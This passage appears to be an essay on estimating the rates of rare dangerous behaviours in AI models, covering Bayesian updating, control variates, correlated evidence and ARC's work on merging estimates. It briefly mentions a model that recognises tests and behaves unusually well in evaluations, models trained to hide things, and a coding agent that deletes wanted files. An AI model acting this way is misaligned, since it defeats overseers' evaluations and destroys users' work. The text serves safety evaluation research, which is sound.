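A hundred identical outputs are overwhelming evidence against a prediction of half +1 and half −1. Tests for rare behaviors seldom give such a clear result, so the conclusion depends much more on what the developer believed before the test.

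A calculated rate usually comes without an estimate of the chance that the calculation missed something. Christiano and colleagues show how misleading this can be with pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would be infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The calculation accounted for bad luck but not for the chance of overlooking a connection like this, which the developer has to estimate separately.

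Suppose an analysis of the weights puts the rate of a dangerous behavior at one in a billion. The developer gives this estimate a 98% chance of being right. There is a 1% chance that the analysis missed a common cause that makes several conditions occur together, in which case the rate is one in a thousand. There is another 1% chance that it missed a rare trigger, in which case the rate is one in a million. The developer then tests the model on 10,000 random inputs.

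To update the three probabilities with Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies each one by the chance of the observed result if that possibility is true, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. The chance of 10,000 clean runs is nearly 1 if the explanation holds, 0.99 if there is a rare trigger, and about 0.000045 if there is a common cause.

| Possibility | Rate | Before the test | After no failures | After two failures |
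|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation holds | 10^-9 | 98% | 99% | 0.0002% |
| It missed a common cause | 10^-3 | 1% | 0.00005% | 98% |
| It missed a rare trigger | 10^-6 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The clean test nearly excludes the common cause but hardly affects the rare trigger, which would produce a failure in only about 1% of such tests. To find the probability that the next output is dangerous, the developer multiplies each rate by its probability and adds the results:

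0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.0000005 × 10^-3 + 0.01 × 10^-6 ≈ 1.15 × 10^-8.

This expected rate was about 10^-5 before the test, so the clean runs reduced it almost 900-fold. It is still more than 11 times the rate from the explanation, even though the explanation is 99% likely to be right. The rare trigger accounts for about 87% of the expected rate, so if the next run failed, the developer should put the probability of a rare trigger at 87%.

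An unlikely arrangement can account for most of a small quantity in physics too. Christiano and colleagues consider 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless billiard table, moving in random directions, and ask how likely it is that most of them are on the left at a later time t. If each ball moves independently, this probability approaches 50% exponentially fast. But the balls may all start out moving almost straight up and down, in which case they stay on the left and never collide. The chance of this shrinks only in proportion to 1/t^15, so when t is large enough, it accounts for most of the small remaining excess over 50%.

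The expected rate in the example depends heavily on the 1% probability that the developer assigned to a rare trigger. If they had started with 0.1%, the expected rate would be about 2.5 × 10^-9. Neither the explanation nor the test provides this starting probability. The best evidence for it would be a record of how often similar explanations of other networks missed a trigger, but few such records exist. More testing could also help, but cutting the trigger's probability from 1% to 0.1% would take about 2.3 million more clean runs.

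If the test had produced two failures, the probability of the common cause would have risen to about 98%, even though it fits that result badly, because the other two possibilities fit even worse. At a rate of 10^-3, 10,000 runs would produce ten failures on average, and the chance of exactly two is only 0.2%. If the developer had also given a starting probability of 0.1% to a rate of 2 in 10,000, the probability of that rate would have risen to about 92%. When all the listed possibilities fit a result badly, the developer should suspect that the right one isn't on the list.

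### Combining a cheap prediction with real runs

When a behavior is common enough to appear in tests, researchers can use a statistical method called a control variate to combine a prediction with a count from those tests, without first deciding how far to trust the prediction.

Let f(x) be 1 if the network shows the behavior on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Let g(x) be a cheap prediction of f(x), perhaps from a simplified account of the network's internals. The prediction has to be cheap enough that the tester can find its average, μ, over the whole input distribution. The tester then runs the network on a random sample of inputs and computes

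p ≈ (sample average of f) − c × (sample average of g − μ).

The last bracket measures how unusual the sample is. Suppose a coding agent deletes wanted files in 3% of 1,000 sampled tasks. The fast predictor's average is 2.6% on these tasks and 2% on all tasks, so the sample probably contains more risky tasks than usual. With c = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 3% − 0.9 × 0.6%, or about 2.5%.

The best value of c is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of g. With this value, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of plain sampling, where ρ is the correlation between f and g. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to 1 − 0.81, or 19%, of its original value. In the example, the standard error falls from about 0.5 to about 0.2 percentage points, and plain sampling would need more than five times as many runs to match that. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 helps much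 less, leaving 75% of the variance.

The correction can work even when the prediction is inaccurate. If g is always twice as high as it should be, the best c is half as large and the correction works just as well. If g is unrelated to f, the best c is zero and the tester just uses the plain count. A bad predictor therefore wastes effort but doesn't bias the result, as long as μ is the right average for the same input distribution and there are enough runs to estimate c well. Some contestants in ARC's estimation contest used calculated activations in a similar way.

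This doesn't help with behaviors that never appear in the sample. If f is zero in every run, its covariance with g is zero too, and the formula gives an estimate of zero no matter what the predictor outputs for untested inputs.

### Estimates with the same flaw

Agreement between several methods should raise a developer's confidence less if the methods could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that one in ten models has a serious flaw, and that each of three checks misses a flawed model 10% of the time but never flags a sound one. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss a flawed model one time in a thousand, and a model that passes all three has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being flawed. But if the checks all rely on the same grader, and every miss is due to that grader's errors, they miss the same models. A model that passes all three then has about a 1 in 90 chance of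 being flawed, the same as after one check.

There is a similar formula for numerical estimates. If k estimates each have variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the variance to a tenth of a single estimate's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten reduces it only to 82%, and adding more estimates can't bring it below 80%.

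Many of the estimates a developer would want to combine may share a flaw. A model that recognizes tests may behave unusually well in every benchmark and red-team exercise. Two simplified accounts of a network may leave out the same rare mechanism because both come from activations on the same familiar inputs. An estimate computed from the weights and a rate measured by sampling can both be wrong about next year's users if they assume the same input distribution.

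Christiano and colleagues give a mathematical example of two good estimates that combine badly. Suppose a set of points is connected by one-way roads, each with a weight. A round trip visits every point once, and its weight is the product of its roads' weights. The aim is to estimate the total weight of all round trips, which is very hard to compute exactly. When all the weights are positive, this is equivalent to estimating how often roads picked at random, with heavier roads more likely, form a round trip.

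In a round trip, exactly one road leaves each point and exactly one enters it. The chance that a random selection of roads meets each condition separately is easy to compute, and each chance gives an estimate of the total. The researchers combined the two by multiplying the chances as if they were independent. On many sets of roads, the combined estimate was more accurate than either one alone. But when a few roads had most of the weight, it was much less accurate than a crude estimate that ignored both conditions.

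The two conditions were failing together because a very heavy road often gets picked twice, and then two of the chosen roads leave the same point and two enter the same point. We can correct for this by treating the conditions as independent only among selections with no repeated road, which means dividing the product of their probabilities by the chance of having no repeats. If that chance is 10% and each condition holds 5% of the time, the simple product is 0.25%, but the corrected estimate is 0.05 × 0.05/0.1 = 2.5%.

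A developer who knows what two estimates have in common can account for it before combining them. For example, if the same grader produced both, the developer can have people check some of its labels to estimate how often it is wrong, adjust both estimates for those errors, and only then treat them as separate evidence.

### Looking for a general rule

Each of these methods works only when someone already knows what kind of evidence they are combining. ARC hoped for a general estimator that could take any set of arguments about a quantity and merge them into one reasonable estimate. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried to define "reasonable", starting from the principle that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

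Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. The average digit is 4.5, so a sensible estimate before calculating any of them is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all 20 digits have been calculated, the estimate equals the correct answer, 78.

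The estimate fell by 12 in the end, but nobody could have predicted the fall at the start. If they could have, they should have started with a lower estimate. Probability theory has a version of this idea called the law of iterated expectations. Write G(Y | A) for the estimate of a quantity Y from a set of arguments A, and let B be a larger set that includes A. The corresponding rule for an estimator is

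G( G(Y | B) | A ) = G(Y | A).

An estimator's current estimate should be its best prediction of what it will estimate after more arguments. Its errors also shouldn't be correlated with any estimate it already has. For instance, a developer whose forecasts were too low for every previous large model should already have raised the forecast for the next one.

Both rules are hard to use. They require the estimator to estimate its own output, so they give little guidance on how it should handle a simple problem. A badly designed estimator might also satisfy the first rule by recognizing questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current estimate, without estimating anything else better.

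The researchers therefore tried using the estimator's actual errors instead of its own estimate of them. They required the error to be uncorrelated with a given predictor X, on average over a distribution of problems. If an estimate f of Y fails this test, adding a multiple of X improves it, and the best multiple is E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²], where E means the average over the problems. This correction is closely related to the one used in control variates. When merging several estimates, we can use linear regression to find the best weight for each.

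Christiano and colleagues tried merging estimates by regression on the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean 0. The answer is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables give three terms, but 20 give about 650 million, so a practical estimate uses shortcuts to add up only some of them. Merging two such estimates by regression requires knowing how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, since a fast method would also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula. They conjecture that no other method can merge the estimates both exactly and efficiently, but they haven't proved it.

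Sampling can give an approximate count of the common terms, which would often be good enough. But sampling takes longer as the estimates become more alike. If two estimates each have an enormous number of terms and differ in only one, the researchers' method takes exponentially long. The researchers left open whether a better method could avoid this.

They met a different obstacle with the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products that each take one number from every row and every column. They considered three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole matrix. Regression merges these easily, but the result can be negative even when the matrix has no negative numbers and its permanent therefore can't be negative. This happens, for example, when a matrix with an odd number of rows contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For matrices without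 negative numbers, a natural alternative is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. This never gives a negative answer, but its errors are predictable on average, so it fails the test.

The researchers also had no principled way to choose the distribution of problems. A developer who relies on a track record has the same problem. An interpretability method might have been right about 90% of small models and 50% of models trained to hide something, and nobody can say for certain which record applies to the next model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a good record over a distribution could not adequately replace their original rules, but had nothing better to propose.

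Other requirements have turned out to be too weak. One, respect for proofs, requires an estimate to lie within any bounds that someone has proved for the quantity. Here the evidence closest to the weights should take priority, provided the proof covers the right inputs and allows for the computer's rounding. Another requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explores these two requirements for logic circuits. Christiano and colleagues describe an algorithm from the thesis that meets both requirements, but its estimates can change when someone adds an argument that contains no information.

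Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given more information. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. In this example the error is bad luck, but someone who wanted to mislead could choose arguments that have this effect, for example by calculating only the positive terms of a long sum. A developer who publishes only the analyses that make a model look safe can mislead readers in the same way, even if every analysis is correct.

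ARC explained in 2025 that it had previously lacked a benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough, and that it now uses the accuracy of random sampling. This has led to progress on one of the problems that caused trouble in 2024, estimating the permanents of random matrices, where the methods of Hilton and colleagues are competitive with sampling. But these methods produce one good estimate for a particular type of problem, and they don't show how to merge arbitrary arguments. Logical induction does combine many sources, but it gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far, so it doesn't provide the deductive rule ARC was looking for.

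### Acting on the less probable estimate

A developer who has assigned probabilities to the three possibilities still has to decide what to do. After 10,000 clean runs, the explanation is 99% likely to be right. If it is, a billion uses of the model would produce about one failure. If there is a rare trigger, they would produce about 1,000. The average over all three possibilities, weighted by probability, is about 11.5 failures.

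Suppose a filter would prevent nearly all failures and would cost as much to build as five failures. If the developer considered only the most probable estimate, they wouldn't build it, because it would prevent only one failure. But they should build it, because on average it prevents more than 11. Most of that average comes from a possibility to which the developer gives a 1% chance.

A developer can build the filter without believing in the trigger. A developer who did believe in it would accept up to 1,000 failures in exchange for the filter, but one who gives the trigger a 1% probability should accept no more than about 11.5.

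They might do better to test first. Another 2.3 million clean runs would reduce the expected number of failures to about two, too few to justify building the filter. If a run failed, they could still build the filter. Allowing for both outcomes, the expected cost falls from five failures to about two, so the extra testing is worthwhile if it costs less than about three failures.

Some testers deliberately report a higher rate than they believe is true, to be on the safe side. A decision-maker who doesn't know this may add a second safety margin and pay for a filter that isn't worth its cost. It is better for testers to report the rate they believe and for the decision-maker to account for the costs.

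The expected rate alone may not be enough either, because it doesn't distinguish a steady rate from a small chance of a much higher one. A steady rate of 1.15 × 10^-8 would mean about a dozen failures in a billion uses, which the developer could plan for. A 1% chance of a rare trigger is more dangerous if 1,000 failures would do more than 1,000 times as much harm as one, for instance because they would overwhelm a hospital. The decision-maker therefore needs to see each possible rate with its probability.
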